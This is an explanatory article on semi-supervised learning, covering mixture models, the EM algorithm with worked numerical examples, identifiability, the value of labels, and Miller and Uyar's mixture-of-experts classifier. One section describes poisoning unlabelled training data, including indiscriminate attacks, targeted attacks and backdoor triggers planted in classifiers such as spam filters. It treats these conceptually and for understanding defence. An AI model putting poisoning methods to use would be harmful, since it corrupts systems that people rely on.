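# Semi-supervised learning: how unlabelled data helps a classifier, and how adversaries use it to mislead one

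## The problem of learning from a few labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small set of labelled examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate mail". The idea goes back to the 1960s, but Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace the present sense of the name to a 1992 paper. The method is attractive when inputs are plentiful but expensive to label. However, people seldom inspect the unlabelled set closely, and an outsider who can add to it may be able to change what the classifier does.

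### Features, classes and the price of a label

A classifier works on a list of numbers called the features of the input. These might be the brightness of each pixel in a medical scan, or the number of times each word occurs in an email. If x stands for the features and y for the class, a labelled example is a pair (x, y), and an unlabelled example is an x whose y is missing. Supervised learning uses only labelled pairs, while unsupervised learning uses only the x's and looks for structure in them, such as groups.

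By 1996, medical images were the standard example of the problem. *A Mixture of Experts Classifier* (Miller and Uyar, 1996) describes the typical case, in which a hospital has many scans but only an expensive specialist can label each one. Labels can be even harder to get in other fields. The examples in *Semi-Supervised Learning Tutorial* (Zhu, 2007) include transcribing telephone calls phonetically, which took 400 hours for each hour of speech, and marking the grammatical structure of 4,000 Chinese sentences, which took two years. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) cites an estimate that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost several million dollars. Zhu concedes, however, that a thousand labels are not hard to get for some tasks. In those cases, the simplest course may be to collect them.

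### What unlabelled examples can and cannot settle

Let p(x, y) be the joint distribution of features and classes, that is, the probability of meeting an input with features x and class y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes how common each kind of input is. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each class given the input's features. A classifier needs the second, because the best guess for an input is the class with the highest p(y|x). Labelled examples provide information about both factors, but unlabelled examples provide information only about p(x). Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples, which would determine p(x) exactly, might reveal nothing new about p(y|x). Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien therefore make it a condition of semi-supervised learning that knowledge of p(x) is useful for inferring p(y|x). Otherwise, unlabelled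 data don't improve the classifier and can make it worse.

Suppose each input has a single feature, making it a point on a line, and belongs to class A or class B. One labelled example of A lies at −1 and one of B at 1. From these alone, a learner would put the boundary halfway between them, at 0. Now suppose it also gets a thousand unlabelled points, which form two separate bell-shaped clumps of equal size, centred on −0.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each clump holds one class, then both labelled points lie to the left of their clump's centre, and the boundary belongs at 0.5, midway between the clumps. Moving it there cuts the error rate from about 8% to about 2.3%. The learner can find the clumps from the unlabelled points alone, and needs the two labels only to tell which class each clump holds. Zhu used a similar line of points to show how unlabelled data can help.

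In the second picture, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and class A changes to class B at 3.7, though nothing in the inputs marks that point. With labelled examples at 2 (class A) and 6 (class B), the boundary could be anywhere between 2 and 6. A million unlabelled examples would confirm that the inputs are spread evenly, but they would be spread just as evenly if the boundary were at 2.5 or 5.5. Only more labels between 2 and 6 can narrow the range.

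Seeger (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, gives the general argument behind the second picture, and it is short. Let μ stand for the parameters of p(x) and θ for the parameters of p(y|x). Suppose that, before any data arrive, the two are independent, so that the prior probability (the one assigned in advance) is p(θ, μ) = p(θ) p(μ). Write X for the labelled inputs, Y for their classes and U for the unlabelled inputs. The probability of all the data then splits as well:

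p(X, Y, U | θ, μ) = p(Y | X, θ) p(X, U | μ)

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, multiplies this by the prior. The factor that contains U depends on μ and not on θ, so for the purpose of learning θ it is a constant and drops out:

p(θ | X, Y, U) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

U no longer appears on the right-hand side, so a learner who starts by assuming independence ends with the same estimate of θ whether there are no unlabelled examples or a billion.

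For unlabelled data to help, the learner has to give up the independence of p(x) and p(y|x). In the first picture, the centres of the two clumps determine both p(x) and the boundary, which lies halfway between them, so whatever the unlabelled points show about p(x) also informs p(y|x). Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, identify this overlap of parameters as the reason some models can benefit from unlabelled data at all. But Seeger warns that if the learner ties p(x) to p(y|x) rigidly and the tie is false, unlabelled data will draw the estimate away from the truth, and that this happens unexpectedly in practical problems as well as in contrived ones.

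Whether p(x) carries information about p(y|x) depends partly on the direction of causation. It generally does when the class causes the features, as an illness causes its symptoms. If the features instead cause the class, as exposure to a toxin causes an illness, p(x) carries no such information, at least under the causal model of Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues that both versions of the survey discuss. The longer version, Mey and Loog (2020), *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, suggests that in medicine one can often tell the two kinds of feature apart, and it points to a method that uses unlabelled data only for the symptoms.

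Unlabelled data can still be of some use when p(x) and p(y|x) are independent, because a classifier's overall error is an average over the inputs it receives, and that average depends on p(x). If no rule the learner can express is right everywhere, information about which inputs are common helps it choose a rule whose mistakes fall on rare ones. Mey and Loog report results of this sort.

### Mixture models, likelihood and responsibility

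The first picture has a standard mathematical form, the mixture model. To produce an example, such a model picks one of several component distributions at random, with fixed weights, and then draws the features from that component. With weights w₁, w₂ and component densities f₁, f₂, the distribution of inputs is

p(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x)

and further components add further terms. In the simplest version each class has one component to itself. Miller and Uyar used more components than classes and let one component serve several classes.

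Given an input, one can ask which component it came from. The responsibility of a component is the probability, under the current model, that it produced the example in question:

r₁(x) = w₁ f₁(x) / [w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x)]

In the example of the two clumps, a new input at 0.25 lies 1.5 standard deviations from the left-hand centre and 2.5 from the right-hand one. With equal weights, the formula gives the left-hand component a responsibility of about 0.88. The mixture model therefore puts the input in class A, whereas the boundary drawn from the two labelled examples alone would put it in class B.

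The likelihood measures how well a model fits. It is the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the observed data (for continuous features, the probability density). A labelled example contributes the weighted density of its own class. An unlabelled one contributes the sum over all classes, because any of them might have produced it. In logarithms, with one component per class:

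log-likelihood = Σ over labelled examples of log [w_y f_y(x)] + Σ over unlabelled examples of log [w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x)]

Fitting the model means finding the weights and component parameters that maximise this total. With labelled data and bell-shaped components, this only requires counting the examples of each class and calculating their averages and spreads. The sum inside the second logarithm prevents this direct calculation, so the usual remedy is EM (expectation-maximisation), which alternates between estimating the missing classes and refitting the model. A model with a high likelihood may still classify poorly. Seeger notes that the total may rise more through a better fit to p(x) than to p(y|x), which is a particular worry when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones.

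### Assumptions that link inputs to classes

Mixture models are one way to tie p(x) to p(y|x), but most methods use a looser assumption. The smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together in a dense region have the same class. The cluster assumption is that examples in the same dense group share a class, so class boundaries run through sparse regions. The manifold assumption is that inputs with many features lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, along which neighbouring inputs tend to share a class.

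Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien defend the cluster assumption with the example of handwritten digits. An image exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would look something like a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. They define the manifold assumption only as the data lying roughly on a low-dimensional surface, while other researchers add a condition on the classes. Mey and Loog attribute much confusion to these two uses of the term. The difference matters because the surface condition alone restricts p(x) but not p(y|x). Mey and Loog also doubt whether anyone can effectively verify such assumptions. Checking that a dense group holds a single class, for example, requires labels from all over the group, which the learner lacks.

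Methods also differ in what they produce. A transductive method assigns classes only to one fixed batch of unlabelled inputs, while an inductive method produces a rule that can classify any input, including those that arrive after training. A transductive method is enough for a radiologist sorting an archive of 10,000 old scans, but a clinic that will see new patients needs an inductive one. Miller and Uyar made this distinction less sharp by observing that any new batch awaiting classification is itself a set of unlabelled examples, so the system can train on the batch before classifying it. This can improve accuracy considerably, but anyone who submits an input to such a system also contributes to its training data.

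### Poisoning and its three aims

So far, the unlabelled inputs have come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later receive. Poisoning breaks that condition. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) group these attacks by aim in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and their grouping has become standard.

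In indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, the adversary wants the classifier to fail as often as possible, for instance so that a company gives up on its spam filter. In targeted poisoning, the adversary wants only one or a few wrong answers, such as letting a particular email through while the filter otherwise works as before. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, any email containing a certain odd phrase would pass as legitimate. To use a backdoor, the adversary has to poison the training data and later put the trigger into the inputs.

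Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest of these attacks to notice, because it lowers accuracy in routine tests. The other attacks can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs that the adversary has not touched. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of inputs with the trigger, that the classifier assigns to the class the adversary wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the adversary supplies, and it depends on whether labelled examples are counted. With 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled examples, 400 poisoned ones make up 1% of the unlabelled set and 0.8% of all data. Carlini caps the adversary at 1% of the unlabelled set, in line with more than a decade of work on poisoning.

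An adversary who can alter only the unlabelled set has no labels to falsify. In the usual backdoor attack, as Cinà and colleagues describe it, the poisoned examples carry both the trigger and the class the adversary has chosen. Without labels, the adversary has to make the training procedure assign the wrong class, and can do so only by changing p(x). For example, adding points to the gap between the two clumps removes the feature the learner would have used to find the boundary.

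Adversaries can easily plant examples in unlabelled data, which often come straight off the public internet, where anyone can post. Cinà and colleagues observe that collecting and labelling data is so expensive that many organisations turn to outside sources they have no reason to trust. Carlini mentions an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. He also notes that unlabelled sets get "strictly less review" than labelled ones. This is hard to fix, because a person who looks at a scan carefully enough to judge whether it belongs in the training set has done most of the work of labelling it. Reviewing every example this way would use up the labour saved by leaving the data unlabelled. Spot checks take less work, but they catch less than one might hope. If 0.1% of a million images are poisoned, a random check of 10,000 will include about ten of them, and the reviewer still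 has to recognise those ten without a false label as a clue.

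## Maximum likelihood with missing labels, 1970 to 1996

Cooper and Freeman (1970), in *On the Asymptotic Improvement in the Outcome of Supervised Learning*, proposed learning from labelled and unlabelled examples together as a new area of research. They derived formulas for the gain from unlabelled examples when samples are large, and worked through one case in detail. In that case, adding unlabelled examples to labelled ones improved the result substantially, even though a machine could learn nothing useful from the unlabelled examples alone.

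For example, suppose that complaints and other messages are equally common, and that the word "refund" occurs in a share a of the complaints and a share b of the rest. Unlabelled messages show only how often the word occurs overall, which is (a + b)/2. If that is 50%, a and b could be 70% and 30%, or 90% and 10%, or the reverse of either. But the learner now knows that a + b = 1, so each labelled message provides information about both shares. With 20 labelled messages of each kind, it can estimate a as precisely as it otherwise could from 40 labelled complaints.

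### The missing label as missing data

A more practical case came from fisheries research. The lengths of halibut of a given age roughly follow a mixture of two normal distributions (bell-shaped curves), one for each sex. A halibut's sex can't be determined easily, so most fish in a sample have a length but no label. In 1973, the statistician David Hosmer worked out how to fit the two curves to such a sample. *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm* (Redner and Walker, 1984) later used the halibut example to introduce the subject.

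Geoffrey McLachlan, working separately, guessed the class of every unclassified observation, refitted the classification rule as if the guesses were true, and repeated the process. He found that the rule approaches the best possible one as the number of unclassified observations grows, provided the classified samples are moderately large. In his simulations, a single round lowered the average error. *The Numerical Evaluation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates of the Parameters* (Walker, 1976), a report for NASA's earth observation programme, extended Hosmer's calculation to any number of classes and features.

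Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, showed that many such procedures were instances of a single procedure. They treated the observed data as an incomplete record of a fuller data set. For a mixture, a full record contains an example's features and the component that produced it, and an unlabelled example is a record with the component missing. They credited many earlier authors, including Hosmer and Victor Hasselblad. Hasselblad had reported in the 1960s that the procedure always raised the likelihood in practice, but had not proved that it must. Leonard Baum and colleagues proved it for a special case in 1970, apparently without noticing how general their argument was.

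Dempster and colleagues exclude, roughly speaking, cases in which a value is missing because of what it would have been, and this condition also applies when the missing values are labels. A hospital meets it by picking scans for labelling at random, but not by recording a diagnosis only for patients who turn out to be ill. In the second case, a missing label is evidence that the patient is healthy, and the standard calculation ignores that evidence.

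### Deriving the two steps

Let φ be all the parameters of a mixture with one component per class, and let ℓ(φ) be the log-likelihood. As before, ℓ(φ) is the sum of log [w_y f_y(x)] over the labelled examples plus the sum of log [w_A f_A(x) + w_B f_B(x)] over the unlabelled ones.

For simplicity, suppose both components are one-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means m_A and m_B. A labelled example x of class A contributes log w_A − (x − m_A)²/2 to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. With labelled examples only, setting the derivative with respect to m_A to zero gives the average of the labelled A's as the estimate of m_A.

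In the unlabelled sum, the logarithm applies to a total of two exponentials and cannot cancel either of them. The derivative of one unlabelled term with respect to m_A is r_A(x)(x − m_A), where r_A(x) is the responsibility of component A for x. If n_A is the number of labelled A's, setting the derivative of the whole log-likelihood to zero gives

m_A = [Σ over labelled A's of x + Σ over unlabelled of r_A(x) x] / [n_A + Σ over unlabelled of r_A(x)]

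This has the form of a weighted average in which a labelled A counts fully and an unlabelled example counts in proportion to its responsibility. But the responsibilities on the right depend on m_A and m_B, so nobody can compute the average without already knowing those values.

EM avoids this problem by alternating between two steps. The E-step (E for expectation) holds the parameters at their current values and computes the responsibilities. Each responsibility is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the example came from that component and 0 otherwise. The M-step (M for maximisation) holds the responsibilities fixed and computes new parameters from the weighted averages. EM then returns to the E-step with the new parameters.

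The weights also need updating if they are unknown, and the formula depends on how the labels were collected. If examples were drawn at random and then labelled, the new w_A is the sum of n_A and all the responsibilities r_A(x), divided by the total number of examples. If a hospital instead chose to label 50 healthy patients and 50 ill ones, those counts can't be used to estimate how common the illness is, so the estimate of w_A should use only the unlabelled examples. Walker worked out the equations for both kinds of sample.

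### Why the likelihood never falls

The proof rests on Jensen's inequality. Because the graph of the logarithm bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Take one unlabelled example and any two positive numbers q_A and q_B that add up to 1. Then

log [w_A f_A + w_B f_B] = log [q_A (w_A f_A / q_A) + q_B (w_B f_B / q_B)] ≥ q_A log (w_A f_A / q_A) + q_B log (w_B f_B / q_B)

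The two sides are equal when w_A f_A / q_A equals w_B f_B / q_B, which happens exactly when q_A and q_B are the responsibilities.

Now put the responsibilities from the E-step in place of q_A and q_B for every unlabelled example, and add the labelled sum unchanged. The result is a function B(φ) that lies on or below the log-likelihood everywhere and touches it at the current parameters. In B(φ) each logarithm applies to a single component, so maximising it takes only the weighted averages above. The M-step finds that maximum. Therefore

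ℓ(new φ) ≥ B(new φ) ≥ B(old φ) = ℓ(old φ)

The first step holds because B never exceeds ℓ, the second because the M-step maximised B, and the last because B equals ℓ at the old parameters. Dempster and colleagues arranged the terms differently but used the same inequality. They also noted that the M-step only needs to raise B, not maximise it, which helps when the exact maximum is hard to compute.

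### Five points on a line

Suppose a learner has a point labelled A at 0, a point labelled B at 3, and unlabelled points at 1, 4 and 5. The learner knows that both classes have variance 1 and weight ½, so only the two means are unknown. The labelled points give the starting values m_A = 0 and m_B = 3, which put the boundary at 1.5.

With equal weights and variances, the responsibility of B simplifies to

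r_B(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(m_B − m_A)(x − c)])

where c is the boundary, midway between the means. For the point at 1 the exponent is −3 × (1 − 1.5) = 1.5, which gives a responsibility of 1/(1 + 4.48) = 0.18. The points at 4 and 5 lie far on B's side, and B's responsibility for each is above 0.999. That completes the first E-step.

In the M-step, A's mean is an average over its labelled point at 0, 0.82 of the point at 1, and negligible fractions of the other two:

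m_A = 0.82 / 1.82 = 0.45

B's mean takes in its labelled point at 3, 0.18 of the point at 1, and almost all of the points at 4 and 5:

m_B = (3 + 0.18 + 4.00 + 5.00) / (1 + 0.18 + 1.00 + 1.00) = 12.18 / 3.18 = 3.83

The boundary moves to (0.45 + 3.83)/2 = 2.14. The point at 1 is now further from the boundary, so B's responsibility for it drops to 0.02 in the next E-step, and the means move again.

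| Round | r_B(1) | r_B(4) | r_B(5) | m_A | m_B | Boundary | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 | 3 | 1.500 | −10.8584 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 | 0.451 | 3.828 | 2.139 | −9.3342 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.9981 | 0.9999 | 0.498 | 3.979 | 2.239 | −9.2955 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.9978 | 0.9999 | 0.501 | 3.987 | 2.244 | −9.2954 |

Further rounds leave the boundary at 2.244 to three decimals, and the log-likelihood rises at every step, as the proof requires. A new input at 2 now goes to class A, whereas the labelled points alone would have put it in class B. If the learner had assigned each unlabelled point entirely to its more likely class, as in McLachlan's approach, the means would have been 0.5 and 4 and the boundary 2.25. The two results are close here because only the point at 1 was ever in much doubt.

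That is also why EM finishes so quickly in this example. Dempster and colleagues showed that its speed near the end depends on how much information the missing entries would have added. Here, each round leaves about a twentieth of the remaining distance to the final boundary. When classes overlap heavily, EM can take a very large number of rounds because the labels would have added a great deal of information. Walker had already analysed a remedy, moving the parameters further in each round than the plain update does. Close to the solution and with enough unlabelled data, EM still converges with any step up to twice the usual length, and the best step is always longer than the usual one.

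### Where EM stops, and what the labels do

EM may stop at a local maximum, where every small change to the parameters lowers the likelihood even though some distant setting would give a higher one. Less often, it stops at a saddle point, where a small random change to the parameters would let it start increasing the likelihood again. Redner and Walker knew of no reliable way to find all the local maxima, so they advised finding as many as feasible and keeping the highest.

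Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable without labels. If A and B exchange their means and weights, the unlabelled sum does not change, so each maximum has an equal one with the names reversed. Labels distinguish the two, because exchanging the names lowers the labelled sum. They also provide a sensible starting point, which can matter more in larger problems.

The five points show why. If EM starts with the means the wrong way round, A at 4 and B at 1, the two labelled points reverse their order within three rounds, and EM converges to the same answer as before. Now suppose there are a hundred copies of each unlabelled point and still only two labels. From the same start, EM converges with A's mean at 4.48 and B's at 1.07. It has found the two groups but swapped their names, and it even puts the point at 0, which is labelled A, in class B. A correctly named solution has a higher likelihood,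 but two labels among 302 points have too little influence to move EM towards it. EM would have found that solution at once if it had started from the labelled points.

Labels also prevent a failure that can occur when the variances are unknown. If one component is centred on a single unlabelled point and its variance shrinks towards zero, the density at that point grows without limit. The other component still accounts for the remaining points, so the likelihood has no maximum. Redner and Walker credit Hosmer with observing that, with one feature, two labelled examples per class are enough to rule this out. A component cannot shrink onto one point without giving its other labelled point a density near zero. With n features, each class needs more than n labelled examples.

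### Identifiability

If EM finds the highest maximum and the unlabelled data are unlimited, the learner knows p(x) exactly but may still not know the components. A family of mixtures is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions p(x), except when the settings differ only in the order of the components. In an identifiable family, p(x) determines the components and their weights, but not which class each component represents. Mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable.

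The "refund" example is not identifiable, because many pairs a and b give the same overall frequency. The same problem arises when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 with a class boundary at 3.7. That distribution is a mixture of an even spread from 0 to 3.7 and another from 3.7 to 10, but a split at any other point, with suitable weights, gives the same distribution.

Non-identifiability is sometimes less damaging than the definition suggests. In *Practical Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multivariate Bernoulli Distributions*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Renals studied mixtures for inputs with many yes-or-no features, such as whether each word occurs in a document. These mixtures are not identifiable in theory, but in experiments the estimates still produced meaningful results.

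The opposite problem, a mixture that is identifiable in theory but impractical to estimate, is probably more common. Redner and Walker calculated how precisely one can estimate two normal components from unlabelled data alone when their weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and both variances are 1. Bringing the standard error of every parameter down to 0.1 takes about 3,000 observations if the means are 3 apart, and on the order of a million if they are 1 apart.

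### What one label is worth

Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, asked how many unlabelled examples one labelled example is worth. He and Vittorio Castelli answered in two papers, in 1995 and 1996. In the first, they assumed an identifiable mixture of two classes and unlimited unlabelled data. The learner can then work out both components, and from them the exact boundary between the regions where each class is more likely, but not which region belongs to which class. With no labels it has to guess, so its expected error is ½.

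Let R be the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the problem. The learner receives one labelled example and gives that example's class to the region in which it falls. With probability 1 − R the example lies on its own class's side of the boundary. The names are then right and the error is R. With probability R the example lies on the wrong side, both names are wrong, and the error is 1 − R. The expected error is therefore

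(1 − R) × R + R × (1 − R) = 2R(1 − R)

If R is 0.1, a single label reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.18. With more labels, the learner can take a majority vote. A vote of three labels names the regions wrongly with probability 0.028, which lowers the expected error to about 0.122. With five labels, that probability falls to 0.0086 and the expected error to about 0.107.

A better method than voting also takes into account how far each labelled example lies from the boundary, since a label far inside a region is stronger evidence. The probability of wrong names then falls roughly as exp(−Dl), where l is the number of labels. For components f₁ and f₂ with weights w and 1 − w,

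D = −log [2 √(w(1 − w)) ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx]

The integral measures how much the components overlap, from 0 if they never overlap to 1 if they are identical. With equal weights and identical components, D is 0 and labels are useless. For two equally common normal classes with R = 0.1, D is about 0.82, so in the long run each extra label cuts the chance of naming the components wrongly by more than half.

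The 1996 paper dealt with a finite number u of unlabelled examples and an unknown mixing weight. In its easier case, the learner knows which density belongs to which class and only has to estimate the weight. An unlabelled example is then worth a fixed fraction of a labelled one, equal to the ratio of the information each carries about the weight. If the classes hardly overlap, the features almost determine the class, so the fraction is close to 1.

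In the harder case the learner knows the two densities but not which class has which. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, summarise the result as an error above R of order

1/u + exp(−Dl)

provided that u grows somewhat faster than the cube of l. The first term comes from misjudging the weight, which puts the boundary in the wrong place, and the second from misnaming the regions. The two are equal when u = exp(Dl). With D = 0.82 and constant factors ignored, 10 labels are in balance with about 3,700 unlabelled examples, and 20 labels with more than 13 million. This is the sense in which labelled examples are "exponentially more valuable".

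In practice, the densities are usually unknown. Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1994), in *The Complexity of Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples*, took up Cover's question for two normal classes whose means the learner has to estimate. They too found an error that falls exponentially with the number of labels but only as a power of the number of unlabelled examples. In the 1995 version of their theorem, as Sinha and Belkin restate it, the part of the error that depends on unlabelled examples is of order d/u^(1/3) for d features and u unlabelled examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. The 1994 analysis had a slower rate, with a fifth root in place of the cube root. Both are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough. If the learner does not know that the classes are normal and has to estimate their densities without assuming a shape, the number of unlabelled examples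 that match one label grows exponentially with the number of features, rather than as a power of it.

Labelled examples have an exponential advantage only in naming the regions, a small task that takes a handful of labels. After that, labelled examples too can only refine the boundary, and the error falls much more slowly as they accumulate, at a rate that Sinha and Belkin put at roughly √(d/l). Unlabelled examples compare far better at this stage. Terence O'Neill calculated in 1978 that, for two normal classes with the same spread, an unlabelled observation carries between about a fifth and two-thirds as much information about the boundary as a labelled one, over the range of separations that matters in practice. If labelling a scan costs a hundred times as much as collecting it, unlabelled scans are clearly better value once the regions have been named.

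Shahshahani and Landgrebe (1992), in *Asymptotic improvement of supervised learning by utilizing additional unlabeled samples*, similarly found that, for large samples from a normal mixture, learning from both labelled and unlabelled examples is always better than learning from the labelled ones alone. All these guarantees assume that the model has the right form. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, consider this assumption almost certainly untrue of real text. One way to make a mixture fit real data better is to allow more components than classes. Shahshahani and Landgrebe did this in a 1994 paper, but each component still belonged to a single class. Miller and Uyar removed that restriction in 1996.

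## The mixture-of-experts classifier, 1996 to 1998

Miller and Uyar, two electrical engineers at Pennsylvania State University, let the class vary within a component. If 70% of the patients in a dense group are ill and 30% are healthy, their model can record those proportions instead of assigning the whole group to one class.

### A table of classes for each component

An ordinary mixture model picks component j with probability w_j, then draws the features x from that component's density f_j. This model adds a third step, drawing class k with probability b_j(k). The numbers b_j(k) form a table with one row per component, and each row adds up to 1. Miller and Uyar decided against a more general version, in which the class also depends on x, because it needs many more parameters, which would probably hurt accuracy when labels are scarce.

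Since nobody observes the component, the probability of class k is an average of the table entries, weighted by the responsibilities r_j(x):

P(k | x) = Σ over j of r_j(x) b_j(k)

In a mixture of experts, a gate sets how much weight each expert gets for a given input. Here the gate is the set of responsibilities r_j(x), and the expert for component j is its row of the table, which is the same for every x. In the standard mixture of experts, which Kwon, Mukherjee and Bien (2024) review in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Noisy Mixture of Experts Models*, the gate is a separate function fitted to labelled examples. Miller and Uyar's gate is computed from the component weights and densities, which also determine p(x), so unlabelled examples help to fit it. In the mixture-of-experts layers of large language models, the experts are parts of a neural network, and the gate sends each piece of text to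 only a few of them, mainly to save computation.

Suppose a medical test gives a single number. The readings form two equally large groups, centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the first group 10% of patients are ill, and in the second 70%. For a reading of 3, the second component has a responsibility of 0.982, so the probability of illness is

0.018 × 0.1 + 0.982 × 0.7 = 0.69

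The probability of illness reaches one half at a reading of 2.17, where the second component's responsibility is two-thirds. It never exceeds 0.7, however high the reading. If each component had to belong to one class, the boundary would be at 2, and the model would give a patient with a reading of 4 a probability of illness above 99.9%, even though nearly a third of such patients are healthy.

### When shared components help

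The older model, with one class to a component, is a special case in which each row of the table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It can represent a mixed group only by placing two components in the same place, one for each class. Titsias and Likas (2001), in *Shared Kernel Models for Class Conditional Density Estimation*, give an example with two groups, each containing many points of one class and a few of the other. Two shared components describe these data well, whereas the older model needs four. The reduction in parameters grows with the number of features. With 36 features and six classes, an extra component with a full covariance matrix adds 702 parameters besides its weight, while a row of the table adds only five.

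Sharing components can also do harm. In another of Titsias and Likas's examples, one class forms a single group and the other forms two groups far apart. With only two components available, giving one to each class worked better than sharing them. Gaussier and Goutte (2005), in *Learning from partially labelled data*, describe a related problem with classes of very unequal size. They fitted eight shared components to four classes. Three components covered almost only the largest class, and the other five held mixtures of all the classes. With more unlabelled data, they could estimate those five components more accurately, but that wouldn't help separate the classes inside them. One remedy is to start the table with only zeros and ones. EM never changes a zero, so each component stays with the class it started in.

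The table also relaxes the cluster assumption. A group can contain more than one class, but its classes must be mixed in the same proportions throughout. If the ill patients in the second group were concentrated at its upper end, the table would not show this, and no amount of unlabelled data would correct it. In *Semisupervised mixture modeling with fine-grained component-conditional class labeling and transductive inference*, Miller, Lin and colleagues (2009) let the proportions vary within a component, so that a labelled example has more influence on nearby points. On several standard data sets, this was more accurate than both the earlier model and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the classes of the closest labelled examples.

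### An old neural network as a probability model

Miller and Uyar's classifier is equivalent to the radial basis function network, a neural network that was already in wide use. Each unit j in the network has a bell-shaped response φ_j(x), which is strongest for inputs near the unit's centre. The score for class k is Σ over j of v_jk φ_j(x), where the v_jk are adjustable weights, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the scores and target values for the correct class, so every training example needs a label.

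*Combined Learning and Use for a Mixture Model* (Miller and Uyar, 1998) treats the equivalence at length. One direction is immediate, because the denominator of r_j(x) is p(x), which is the same for all classes. The most probable class is therefore the one with the largest Σ over j of w_j b_j(k) f_j(x), which is the score of a network with weights w_j b_j(k).

Converting the network into a mixture model takes an extra step, because the network's weights may be negative and probabilities can't be. Adding a constant to all the weights of one unit raises every class's score by the same amount, so it leaves the decision unchanged. One can therefore make all the weights positive and rescale each bell curve into a probability density. Unit j's share of the total weight is then w_j, and the fraction of unit j's weight that goes to class k is b_j(k). Such a network is implicitly a mixture model,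 and could be trained by maximum likelihood on labelled and unlabelled examples together.

### Two versions of EM

The log-likelihood has the same two parts as before, except that several components can now account for a labelled example:

Σ over labelled examples of log [Σ over j of w_j f_j(x) b_j(c)] + Σ over unlabelled examples of log [Σ over j of w_j f_j(x)]

where c is the class on the label. Miller and Uyar derived two EM algorithms for maximising it, which differ in what they treat as missing. In EM-I, only the component is missing, for labelled and unlabelled examples alike. In EM-II, the class of each unlabelled example is missing too.

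Both begin by computing responsibilities. For an unlabelled example these are the usual r_j(x). For a labelled one, the class is further evidence about the component:

r_j(x, c) = w_j f_j(x) b_j(c) / Σ over i of w_i f_i(x) b_i(c)

In the medical example, a reading of 2 is halfway between the groups, so an unlabelled patient with that reading counts half towards each. If the patient is labelled "ill", the second component's responsibility rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. If the patient is labelled "healthy", it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25.

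Let r_j stand for whichever responsibility applies to an example, and R_j for the sum of r_j over all N examples. Both algorithms then update the weights, means and covariances in the same way:

w_j = R_j / N

m_j = Σ r_j x / R_j

S_j = Σ r_j (x − m_j)(x − m_j)ᵀ / R_j

They differ only in the table. Let L be the labelled mass of a component, meaning the sum of its responsibilities for labelled examples, and let L_k be the part of L that comes from examples of class k. Let U be its unlabelled mass. For this component, EM-I sets

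b(k) = L_k / L

and EM-II sets

new b(k) = [L_k + U × old b(k)] / (L + U)

EM-II thus divides each unlabelled example among the classes according to the current table, and counts those fractions along with the real labels.

EM-II seems to use more information, but the fractions only repeat what is already in the table. When the algorithm has converged, the old and new values are equal, so

b = (L_k + U b) / (L + U)

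Multiplying out gives b L + b U = L_k + U b. The terms with U cancel, leaving b = L_k / L, the same value as in EM-I. Since all the other updates are identical, any stopping point of one algorithm is also a stopping point of the other, provided every component has some labelled mass. The two algorithms can still reach different local maxima from the same start, because their estimates differ along the way. Miller and Uyar found that the two performed comparably in practice.

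The two algorithms can also differ in speed. Suppose the second component in the medical example has a labelled mass of 10, with 7 of it labelled ill, and an unlabelled mass of 90. If its table entry for illness starts at 0.5 and the masses stay fixed, they proceed as follows.

| Round | EM-I | EM-II |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
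| 30 | 0.700 | 0.692 |

Each round of EM-II closes a fraction L/(L + U) of the gap, which is a tenth here. With 99 unlabelled examples to every labelled one, halving the gap would take 69 rounds.

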